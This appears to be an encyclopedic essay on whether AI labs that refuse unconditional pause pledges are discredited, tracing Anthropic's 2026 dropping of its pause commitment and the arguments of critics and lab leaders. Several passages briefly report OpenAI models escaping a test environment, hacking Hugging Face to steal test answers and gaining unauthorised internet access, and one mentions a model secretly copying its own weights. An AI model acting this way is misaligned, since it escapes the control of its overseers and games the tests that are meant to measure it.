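# Whether refusing an unconditional pause pledge discredits a safety-focused AI lab

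## What a pause pledge is and how the dispute arose

A pause pledge is a promise by an artificial intelligence (AI) company to stop training or releasing new models if they become more dangerous than the company's safeguards can handle. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made such a promise in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. Since then, the dispute has been about companies that say they build the most advanced AI to make AI safer, but will not promise to stop if their rivals continue. Critics see this refusal as a sign that these companies are racing like everyone else. The companies answer that a halt by one of them would achieve little, and that only a halt shared with rivals is worth promising.

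### Training a model and releasing it

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models that are at or near the most capable yet built. A model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. Engineers train it by running huge quantities of text and other data through it while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Pre-training, the first stage, gives the model its general abilities, and later stages shape how it behaves.

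Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) names data, computation and better algorithms as the three ingredients of progress. It also says that several of the company's founders showed in 2019 that larger models with more training data improve predictably. A lab can therefore expect its next, bigger training run to produce a more capable model, so a promise to halt is mostly a promise not to start or finish that run.

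Release means letting customers use the model, but the danger can begin earlier. In the first version of its policy on catastrophic risk, Anthropic (2023) separated deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely possessing one. Thieves might steal the weights, for instance, or the model might escape during internal use. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research system, had broken out of a closed test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they then hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. A pledge limited to release would not have covered the unreleased system.

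### Why a company that fears AI would build it

Anthropic starts from the premise that others will build powerful AI anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the odds of disaster depend on how developers train, test and restrain their models, rather than being fixed like those of a dice throw. He concludes that a careful developer at the frontier can lower the risk from everyone's models through research, example and law.

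The research argument is the oldest. Anthropic held in 2023 that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety techniques work only on large models, and that if future models are very dangerous, only work on large models will produce convincing evidence of it. On this view, a lab well behind the frontier would be studying the wrong models. Anthropic conceded that such research might speed up the technology it worried about. As an example of restraint, it cited its decision to reserve the first Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

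The argument from example is called the "race to the top". Amodei uses the phrase to mean adopting a responsible practice and letting market-like pressure push rivals to copy it, not building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. His main example is hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he writes that those companies almost always then take an interest in the practice.

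There is some evidence for the effect, but it comes from Anthropic, which has the most reason to see it. Anthropic (2026) noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its 2023 policy within a few months. It also said the ideas behind such policies helped shape laws in California and New York and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act, all of which push frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. The timing is consistent with this account, but Anthropic had itself drawn on a framework by the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, an outside testing group, and on proposals then circulating in several governments. Its rivals may have been responding to the same pressures.

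Amodei admits that a leading lab can do more to push others to improve safety, but also accelerates the field. The pause pledge was part of Anthropic's answer to that problem. In March 2023, while discussing this trade-off, the company said it planned to commit publicly to building models beyond a certain level of capability only if they could meet safety standards. The policy followed that September. The pledge was therefore part of the case for having such a lab at all, which partly explains why its withdrawal caused so much trouble.

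A safety-focused lab is a frontier lab whose stated reason for building advanced AI is to make its arrival safer. Anthropic clearly fits this description. OpenAI fits it more loosely. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* gives the company's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity, and adds that powerful systems must stay under human control. But a lab can hold to that mission without claiming that its own presence at the frontier lowers the risk.

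### Four promises that people confuse

"Will you pause?" can ask a lab for at least four different things:

1. To halt now. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called in 2023 for a pause in "giant AI experiments". Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a compulsory version in September 2026, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
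2. To halt when the lab's own danger test is met, whatever rivals do. Anthropic's 2023 policy is the model for this one, the unconditional pause pledge.
3. To halt if rivals also halt. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that the company expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.
4. To slow down without halting, which the labs began in 2026 to call pacing. "Pacing does not mean halting model training," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One small example is the 14-day wait that Anthropic has since adopted, on trial, between training a frontier-advancing model and using it for research on more capable ones, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports.

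The dispute is about the unconditional pause pledge, a lab's promise to halt if a specified finding or event occurs, whatever its rivals do. That finding or event is the stopping condition, so "unconditional" means only that the pledge has no condition about rivals. The pledge doesn't require a lab to stop today, and a lab that made it could go on training for years, provided its models kept passing the test or its safeguards kept up. Even Anthropic's original version was not quite absolute, because the company reserved the right to loosen it in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe.

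A promise to join a coordinated pause, in which several labs or states halt together and check on one another, requires much less of a lab for now. According to Favaro and Clark, well-resourced labs in several countries would have to agree to stop under the same conditions, each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped, and somebody would have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They offered to help build these arrangements, which do not yet exist. Until they do, a lab can keep this promise while training as fast as it likes. This does not prove bad faith, but it means the promise is no substitute for the one Anthropic gave up.

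One of Amodei's remarks is hard to categorize. In November 2026 he called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added in parentheses that if Anthropic ever came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This is better read as a statement of intent than as an unconditional pledge. It looks like a pledge because he attached no condition about rivals, but he named no test or finding in that sentence that would settle whether AI could be built safely, so an outsider could not tell from it whether the time to stop had come.

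News coverage has made it harder to tell the promises apart. The Straits Times covered the June essay under the headline *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), though the essay proposed only that the world have the option of slowing or pausing. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) presents the same essay as a return of the 2023 demand.

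Confusing an immediate pause with a pledge to pause once a model is dangerous can lead to bad arguments. Amodei objected to the 2023 proposal because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compared the exercise to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair objection to halting in 2023, but it doesn't apply to a pledge that takes effect only once a model is dangerous, because researchers would then have something worth studying. Critics can make the opposite mistake of assuming that training a new model now is enough to break an unconditional pledge.

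### How the dispute unfolded

- 19 September 2023: Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, and committed in it to pause whenever its ability to build models outran its ability to make them safe.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic rewrote the RSP and, as Semafor reported, dropped the pledge.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic called for the option of a coordinated pause, the first frontier lab to do so explicitly according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.
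- 28 July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of frontier labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed its direction.
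- Autumn 2026: OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them gained unauthorised internet access, and Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January.

The signatories of the July statement wanted mechanisms for later use and did not ask anyone to change pace at once, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduced the statement in full. They also wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is the coordination defence. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Within two months OpenAI had delayed training on its own, and Anthropic followed in November. These delays were not pledges, since a lab can stop for a few weeks without having promised to. A lab can also make a pledge and never face the conditions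 that would test it.

### Three ways a lab could be discredited

Someone who says that a refusal "discredits" a lab may mean that the lab is insincere, that its strategy is mistaken, or that outsiders can no longer rely on its word. Each charge needs different evidence, but people who argue about Anthropic switch between them, often within a paragraph.

The charge of insincerity is that the lab talks about safety but wants money, power or simply to win. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, made this charge in advance on the night of the September endorsements. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage. The timing of Anthropic's June call has fed similar suspicions, since it came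 while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, as Fortune (2026) noted. Sacks's inference holds only if a sincere lab would slow down alone. The coordination defence denies this, because a sincere lab might refuse if it thought a lone halt would be useless.

A critic can accuse the company of mistaken strategy without questioning its motives. In a TIME interview quoted by Futurism, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the February rewrite by saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training. Kaplan may sincerely believe this and still be wrong. The answer depends on what rivals, governments and the public would do after one lab stopped, and even people who worry about AI have reached little agreement on that. One commenter on *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, dismissed the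 post's description of one lab stopping alone as wish-fulfilment.

Reliability is a separate question of whether employees, investors, legislators and other labs can plan around what the company tells them. Anthropic had given them reason to. Its *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of its policy, and Anthropic (2025) still described that policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Long before Anthropic rewrote the policy, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* thought it unlikely that the company would stay paused until its safety measures sufficed.

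A critic writing in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, alleging that Anthropic's leaders led investors and staff to believe the company would not push the frontier, and that it then did. The critic advises treating Anthropic as an ordinary lab racing for capabilities. If the allegation is true, it is a good reason to discount the company's assurances, but it does not by itself show what the company wants.

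A lab can fail on one of these counts and pass on another. It might be sincere but badly wrong about what helps, or cynical but scrupulous about keeping its word, having taken care to promise very little. The February 2026 rewrite is direct evidence about reliability, because Anthropic withdrew a public promise before reaching the higher danger levels at which keeping it would have been hardest. The evidence about sincerity is ambiguous, since a lab that never meant the promise could have done the same thing as one that had changed its mind about what would help. The rewrite has almost no bearing on strategy, because changing the wording did not affect whether a lone halt would have done any good in 2023.

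## The critics' case that a lab which will not stop alone is racing

Critics have made this argument piecemeal, in forum threads, blog posts and exchanges on X, many of them in the weeks after Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Put together, it has four steps:

1. The lab says that what it is building may be catastrophic.
2. It names no finding on which it would stop alone.
3. So its rivals decide how far and how fast it goes.
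4. Letting rivals decide that is what racing means.

The labs acknowledge that the danger may be catastrophic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved monitoring and alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend) well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be nearing the ability to build its own successors, Axios reported.

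The labs also come close to admitting that they name no finding that would make them pause alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite at Anthropic, mentions a private document on the circumstances that would call for a lone pause, but has "very low confidence" that anyone could specify them robustly in advance (Karnofsky, 2026, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). OpenAI said in a June report, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to any one lab or company.

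The critics define racing as letting rivals set the pace, so their case depends on showing that rivals decide whether the lab stops. This does not follow from the lab's not naming a finding that would make it stop, because a lab can stop without having promised to. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, without waiting for a rival to go first. The critics need the further claim that a lab which names no such finding will always find a reason to carry on. The journalist Garrison Lovely comes close to saying this. In his view, a company that has decided the race is better with it taking part can never decide not to race.

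Some of the best support for this comes from Anthropic. Lawfare quotes the company's explanation that a lone pause would achieve little because it "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. That reason applies equally to a very dangerous model and a mildly worrying one, as long as a competitor is close behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), worries that it will serve as a nearly universal excuse. Karnofsky denies that the rewrite of the policy means going ahead whatever the risk, but he also does not believe a policy of this sort will make any frontier company pause alone for long.

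Mowshowitz says he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic pauses for an extended period and gives up something significant by doing so. The delays of autumn 2026 were short, and it is debatable whether they come close to meeting that condition. But they do make it hard to maintain that rivals alone decide whether a lab stops. The weaker claim that rivals limit how long a lab thinks it can stop seems safer.

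The word "racing" is also ambiguous. It can describe someone who badly wants to win or someone who keeps up only because falling behind seems worse. Critics switch between these meanings and end up making three charges of very different quality.

### Bad faith

The bluntest charge is insincerity. Landymore, in *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge That Was Supposedly the Whole Point*, argues that the rewritten pledge contradicts the company's reason for existing, and points to the timing. With a $200 million Pentagon contract at stake, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on the day Anthropic published the rewrite and reportedly threatened to cut the company off unless it relaxed its limits on military use.

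The dates don't fit this suspicion well. Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose remarks Mowshowitz reprints, says that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like it from January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text had been circulating for at least three months. In addition, the Pentagon dispute was about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which the pause pledge did not cover. Mowshowitz heard that the board had approved the changes only "very recently", so the dispute might have hastened the vote, but it can't have produced the idea.

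Money is a more serious ground for suspicion. One commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that people could write at such length about the rewrite without mentioning that Amodei stood to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, also stood to become one. Another commenter noted that the stake could pull altruists in the same direction, because people at the company have pledged to give away most of their wealth and their donations might multiply what the world spends on AI safety. The same commenter worried about using this reasoning while holding the shares. These incentives are good reason to expect biased judgement, but they are weak evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes. Mowshowitz, who is scathing about the company's promises, says none of this means Karnofsky or Anthropic doesn't care about safety.

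### A broken promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reports in the comments on Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the RSP bound the company to a mast, as Ulysses had himself tied up to resist the Sirens. He had been pressing them about an older assurance that Anthropic would not push the frontier, which he thought it had broken. He says they replied that any such assurance had been vague, but that the RSP was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to. Some told him Anthropic would pause if it could not secure its models against state-backed hackers. He thought that level of security was unachievable and told them they would change the requirement before they had to meet it.

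Those conversations were mostly private, so the public evidence matters more. The main piece is an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic and says that his posts do not represent the company. A critic had complained that the policy did not make clear under what conditions Anthropic "would actually pause". Hubinger answered that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently had not read the document. According to Mowshowitz, Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would force a pause at some point. Habryka and Hubinger set up a prediction market on the question, with no exception if Anthropic rewrote the commitments, and by April 2026 it stood at about 0%.

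Karnofsky replies that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, and says he wanted them to make companies work harder on safeguards, try out practices that law could later require, and build agreement about the risks. A commenter challenged this by citing his earlier report *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, in which he wrote that developers would delay AI "if needed". A reply quoted a later passage from the report, which proposed escape clauses for when a developer without such commitments was close to building something more capable.

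This clears Karnofsky of changing his story, and Habryka largely agrees that he has been consistent. It is a much weaker defense of Anthropic. Karnofsky had not yet joined when the company made the commitments, and his private understanding of them doesn't establish what his future colleagues were telling people. He accepts that readers could easily get the impression of a binding pledge, and that Anthropic is responsible for it.

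Hubinger instead defends himself by saying that he was describing what the document said, not promising that it would stay the same. He adds that the case for such policies always depended on their turning into regulation, which he now thinks extremely unlikely. His earlier *RSPs are pauses done right* partly supports this, since it presented good policies of this kind as a necessary first step and as the concrete proposal that pause campaigners lacked. But its title could reasonably lead readers to expect a pause.

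Habryka answers that a pledge isn't a pledge if its maker can revise it at will. The condition that turned out to matter, which the text had not listed, was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea. He imagines LessWrong assuring a worried user that its privacy policy clearly forbids sending private messages to third parties. A week later, the site uses a sub-clause to change the policy and sends the messages. The site has wronged the user, even if its assurance accurately described the policy when it was given.

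The comparison is slightly too favourable to Habryka's side, because nothing happens in that week to make the old privacy policy look unwise, whereas political support for AI regulation weakened between 2023 and 2026. But it is right on the main point, which is that people use the word "commit" to tell others what they can rely on when circumstances turn unfavourable.

Thomas's testimony probably counts for more than either man's. He thinks critics have taken the Hubinger exchange out of context, and he says the early versions of the policy had ambiguities "you could drive a truck through". But he concedes that much of the original text, and many statements by employees in 2023 and 2024, gave a far more ironclad picture than the new policy does. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism. Karnofsky had fairly objected that he had seen few tangible specifics about who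 promised what to whom, but that objection is much weaker once a colleague admits to the general pattern.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued to Thomas that Anthropic and its staff had used the stricter reading of its policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments while governments were still somewhat willing to adopt tougher rules. Thomas expected that they had used it to dismiss critics. He agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, though less than talk of staying behind the frontier. He resisted the claim about voluntary commitments because he saw them as a way to make regulation more likely.

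On balance, Anthropic did break an assurance it had let people rely on, even though it had reserved the right to change the policy. Oddly, the critics who press this charge hardest do not think Anthropic should have kept its word. Habryka calls the old policy obviously unworkable, says Anthropic should never have published it, and thinks abandoning it was right, but he wants the company held to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz likewise prefers an open retreat now to a quiet breach later, and asks Anthropic's employees to say "intending" where they used to say "committed". The charge does little to show that the company is racing, since a lab could break a foolish pledge and then slow down for better reasons.

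### Honest people inside a race

Critics who make the structural charge argue that sincere people who have competitors and are free to use their own judgement will keep building, even if nobody lies or breaks a promise.

Karnofsky has explained that under Anthropic's old policy, staff felt pressure to conclude that models were below the danger thresholds, because the alternative might be a ruinous pause. Anthropic relieved that pressure by dropping the commitment to pause, which a LessWrong user called aysja considers backwards. Aysja argues that if the prospect of losing money distorts a company's judgement of risk, that is evidence against letting it govern itself, and that the pressure will grow as the models become more valuable. Karnofsky replies that feeling an unhealthy pressure is not a failure of governance, since people also feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and that a flexible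 policy need not be more reckless. He may well be right that staff will write franker risk reports when less depends on the verdict, but that doesn't settle what would stop the company if a report found that a model was dangerous.

Another commenter in the same discussion objects to how defenders of escape clauses use the word "cautious". The defenders had warned of a world where cautious developers slow down while incautious ones rush ahead. The commenter argues that caution describes what a developer does, not an inherent quality, so it is reasonable to stop calling a lab careful if it drops its binding commitments and moves as fast as it can to keep up with a careless one. Someone answers that the new policy includes recommendations for the whole industry and openly states where Anthropic's own practice falls short of them. The commenter replies with a comparison to a non-vegan preaching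 veganism, saying it is hard to do that successfully.

This seems correct about speed, but labs that train at the same pace can still differ a great deal in how they test their models, guard them and report what they find. Mowshowitz himself expects Anthropic to do much better than the least responsible of its major rivals. But a lab that justifies its place at the frontier by its caution has to point to something it does differently, and it loses that justification if it drops the practice whenever it becomes a serious burden.

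Each lab treats the pace of the others as a fact outside its control. But if they all reason this way, they create the race together, and none of them can excuse itself by calling the race an outside force. aysja makes part of this argument, complaining that Karnofsky's post depends on the race being inevitable and never addresses Anthropic's role in shaping the political landscape the company now laments. Mowshowitz adds that when a leading lab endorses the logic of racing, others become less willing to make sacrifices of their own.

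One commenter supports the point with an analogy to nuclear deterrence. Retaliating after a first strike may do only harm, but a country commits to it to deter the strike. The commenter argues that a commitment to pause likewise had to be judged by what it might have prevented. Even if a lone halt would be useless in the middle of a race, a credible pledge might still have been useful before the race began. The argument about timing is sound, but the analogy is weaker than it looks because retaliation punishes the rival, while a pause gives it the lead. The commenter is also unsure whether a credible pledge would have prevented the race.

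Karnofsky replies that the labs do not all reason alike. He doesn't believe a race is inevitable, but he thinks some companies not far behind the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He declines to name them. If he is right, the more careful labs are not solely responsible for the race and could not end it alone. His answer also creates a problem for Anthropic's later offer to join a verified shared pause, because if one developer near the frontier would never stop, Anthropic would never have to act on the offer.

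### What the pause campaigns ask for

The people who most want AI development to stop are generally not the firmest believers in an unconditional pledge.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says he never had any faith in Anthropic's policy. As far as he can recall, AI companies that promise an expensive safety measure for later have reneged every time they were due to deliver it, with the partial exception of Hassabis. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagree about whether he foresaw this particular reversal. One looked for a written prediction that the policy was empty and found none. Another remembered Yudkowsky making several such predictions in front of about thirty people at a 2024 event, which is decent evidence only for those who were there.

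MIRI also argues that tests of a model's abilities cannot establish that it is safe. If MIRI is right, a pledge that depends on such tests could fail even when the lab keeps it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, imagine an executive who is convinced of having the best chance of anyone, say 80%, of making the technology turn out well, and who therefore feels obliged to get there first. This is another version of the structural charge, in which the executive's sincerity makes the problem worse.

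MIRI proposes an international agreement that would stop everyone. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, also wants a treaty and directs its demands mainly at governments. A promise by one lab would fall far short of what either group thinks is needed.

The hunger strikers of September 2025 differed on this point. Guido Reichstadter, outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, called on the company to stop. Michaël Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind's in London, wanted Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt if the other major developers agreed to. Anthropic offered a similar conditional promise nine months later. One of aysja's complaints in February was that Anthropic had made no such statement, so the company has since given its critics some of what they wanted, at least in words.

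Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop scaling and focus on advocating a pause, but he does not want the old policy to be its reason for stopping. He says that would look as if the company had sabotaged itself with a careless promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back. He would have preferred the safety community to spend the past three years on measures that slow every developer at once, such as legal liability for harm caused by AI, taxes on the chips used to train it and moratoriums on new data centres.

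## The labs' case that only a shared pause is worth promising

Habryka and the labs agree that slowing every developer is better than slowing a single company. The labs conclude from this that no company should promise to stop by itself.

### The argument in premises

Anthropic put most of the coordination defence into one sentence of its February 2026 policy, which PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes. Anthropic warned that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the labs that took the fewest precautions would dictate the field's speed, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. Kaplan gave TIME a shorter version, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

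1. If one careful lab halts, its rivals keep building, so the technology arrives anyway.
2. The lead passes to less careful developers.
3. The lab that halted loses the models its safety research needs, and much of its influence on rivals and governments.
4. Nothing the halt achieves, such as alarming the public, makes up for these losses.
5. A lab should not promise to do something useless or harmful.
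6. So a lab should not promise to halt alone.

The labs' argument depends on the premise that the benefits of a lone halt would be too small to matter, though they seldom say so outright. Karnofsky is an exception. In the political climate of February 2026, he expected a lone pause to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" while helping its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thinks the leading lab is the most credible one to propose a general halt, so a lab that gives up its lead weakens its own case for one.

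If one lab paused alone, the lead might not pass to someone less careful. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Anthropic's June post summed it up as a plan to race ahead because less cautious actors would otherwise win, and asked, "Which less cautious actors, Anthropic?" Amodei points to authoritarian states, and Karnofsky to unnamed companies not far behind the frontier. But Anthropic's closest competitors include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose heads endorsed pacing in September. Losing the lead to one of them would presumably matter much less than losing it to an authoritarian government.

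The claim about lost research is also weaker than it was in 2023. In September 2026 Amodei called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. A lab that stopped training bigger models could keep studying the ones it had. Its findings would eventually become outdated as rivals built newer models, so the claim is plausible for a halt of several years but much less so for one of several months. As for influence, Amodei concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

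Anthropic wrote in its February policy that a lone pause "could" leave the world less safe. That is a reasonable objection to a promise to pause in every case, because pausing may increase the danger in some of them, but it does not show that pausing would be wrong in any particular case.

### Halting alone and promising to

The defence therefore makes two claims that people often confuse. The first is that halting alone is usually wrong. The second, weaker claim is that promising in advance to halt alone is wrong, even if a lone halt may someday be right. Similarly, a civil servant may be sure that some order would make her resign, yet refuse to sign a list of such orders on her first day. Karnofsky believes both claims about AI labs, but his defence of the February rewrite depends mainly on the second.

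He grants that a lone pause could be a good idea in circumstances that might plausibly arise. He even says that a lab might have reason to stop if stopping did not improve the outcome. But he doubts that anyone can yet specify the circumstances reliably enough to be bound by them. Much depends on the political environment, what evidence of danger the lab can produce, and who would find it compelling, and tests of a model's abilities don't measure those things.

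Karnofsky's best example comes from Anthropic. In May 2025 the company switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that a model posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after extensive work, including a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that he was wrong to imagine a single line that a model would cross early enough for a halt to prevent serious risk, but late enough for a campaign for global action to have a realistic chance.

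The old pledge took effect when the lab could no longer show that a model was safe enough, but governments and rivals will probably act only once somebody can show that a model is dangerous. If the first moment comes years before the second, the pledge would force the lab to stop when stopping would persuade few people.

He also objects to how long the halt might last. Readers generally took the old policy to imply that Anthropic would have to protect its most capable models against theft by state-backed attackers. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that protection in time without a pause that might last years, or restrictions that would amount to one. He cites the research organisation RAND, which says the highest level of security it describes is not currently possible.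 He therefore read the pledge as close to a promise to shut down frontier development, even though it looked like an incentive to work harder on security.

Karnofsky prefers to judge a commitment by how much risk it removes relative to how much it hurts the business. He wants ambitious but achievable targets that the lab can be confident will do good. He thinks the old policy did well by this standard when it pushed Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. That work needed help from busy people in many departments, and he believes the company would not have got as far without something like the policy.

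The gap between suspecting danger and proving it is a serious problem for any pledge, and probably the labs' best argument. But it isn't enough to support Karnofsky's position, because a pledge only has to list some of the cases in which a halt would be right, and be right about those. A lab could promise to stop if it caught a model secretly copying its own weights to an outside server, and leave harder cases to judgement. Karnofsky would presumably reply that even then the value of stopping depends on politics. The halt's effect on other people does depend on politics, but he has allowed that a lab may have reasons to stop that don't depend on the effects. If some conduct is wrong whatever rivals do, a lab should be able to say what that conduct is without first forecasting the political climate.

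Rather than simply keeping or dropping the old pledge, Anthropic could also have left the old policy in place and brought in the new one only if it had to invoke an escape clause. Karnofsky discusses this option and leans against it, but says it would not obviously have been the wrong call.

He offers a duty to explain instead. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, the new policy requires it to document how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. He says he would not want the company to go ahead if an industry-wide pause looked achievable. He also admits that the flexibility that allows the company to do the right thing would also allow it to do nothing.

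By his standards, the labs are not yet in a position to promise a shared pause either. He opposes a rule that would make Anthropic pause unless it had evidence that its competitors were taking some precaution, because it can't easily know the state of their safeguards or what models they are using internally. A lab that promised to pause if its competitors did would have similar trouble knowing whether they had paused, until someone could check on them.

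### Where the labs differ

That may be why Anthropic worded its offer of a shared pause so carefully in June 2026. In the company's post on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems would design and build their own successors, Favaro and Clark introduced the offer with "we expect that we would". This is a forecast of the company's behaviour, which is a weaker assurance than a commitment.

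They were also less dismissive of a lone pause than Kaplan had been in February, when he said that it wouldn't help anyone. They wrote that one lab could pause immediately but would accomplish "much less" than a coordinated pause would. A lone pause may therefore still do some good. To conclude that the promise is a bad one, Anthropic must also argue that the disadvantages of stopping alone outweigh that good.

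Favaro and Clark acknowledge that a shared pause would be hard to verify. A training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips and electricity it needs have many other uses. Anyone who secretly continued while the others stopped might take the lead. They think even detecting a breach, a lower standard than verifying compliance, would be much harder than in earlier arms control. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of missiles, as evidence that verification can work, but add that such regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long". Anthropic is therefore choosing between pausing alone, which it could do at once but expects to achieve little, and a shared pause, which it would value but which may not be possible in time. Favaro and Clark say only that if a shared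 pause never becomes possible, companies and governments will face difficult decisions under competitive pressure.

Google DeepMind's Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would favour a pause if everyone joined. Trazzi had gone on hunger strike four months earlier for a similar statement, but he wanted it to cover what DeepMind would do, not just what Hassabis would support. The LessWrong post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* also lists Hassabis among the lab leaders who would like a somewhat slower pace if the labs could coordinate it. The following month, Semafor reported that he and Amodei had both suggested it was impossible for any one company to slow down without regulators. That was too strong, since OpenAI and Anthropic both briefly delayed some of their work later that year.

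OpenAI raised a different objection in June. Chan and O'Brien (2026), in *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, quote an OpenAI report saying that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. This objection is about who has the right to decide, so it would apply even if one lab's pause worked perfectly.

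But OpenAI's argument is a rather weak reason to refuse a pause pledge. A company that stops its own training hardly imposes a pace on the industry, since everyone else is free to continue. Training as fast as possible is also a decision about the pace of AI, and no government asked for it. The argument does count against an agreement among the labs to slow the whole field, unless governments take charge of it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they would like such an agreement.

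By September at least one senior person at OpenAI hoped labs would begin to slow down before shared rules existed. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes Pachocki's hope that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Pachocki also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority. This position departs significantly from the coordination defence, although Pachocki did not say that any lab should bind itself in advance.

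### How Amodei changed his mind

Amodei has changed his position more than anyone else in the dispute, though less than the headlines about him suggest. He complained that researchers would have had nothing useful to do during the pause proposed in 2023. This objection has little to do with coordination, because it would apply equally to a pause that every lab had joined.

In January 2026 Amodei was still thinking in terms of small adjustments. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong response to his essay of that month, complains that humanity is heading for a probable catastrophe while "the responsible one" sees a path only to slight moderation. He then called for stronger government powers. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. According to Axios' *Anthropic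 CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted government to be able to block dangerous models and thought tougher rules might be necessary later. In July he, Clark and Kaplan signed the lab employees' statement on pacing.

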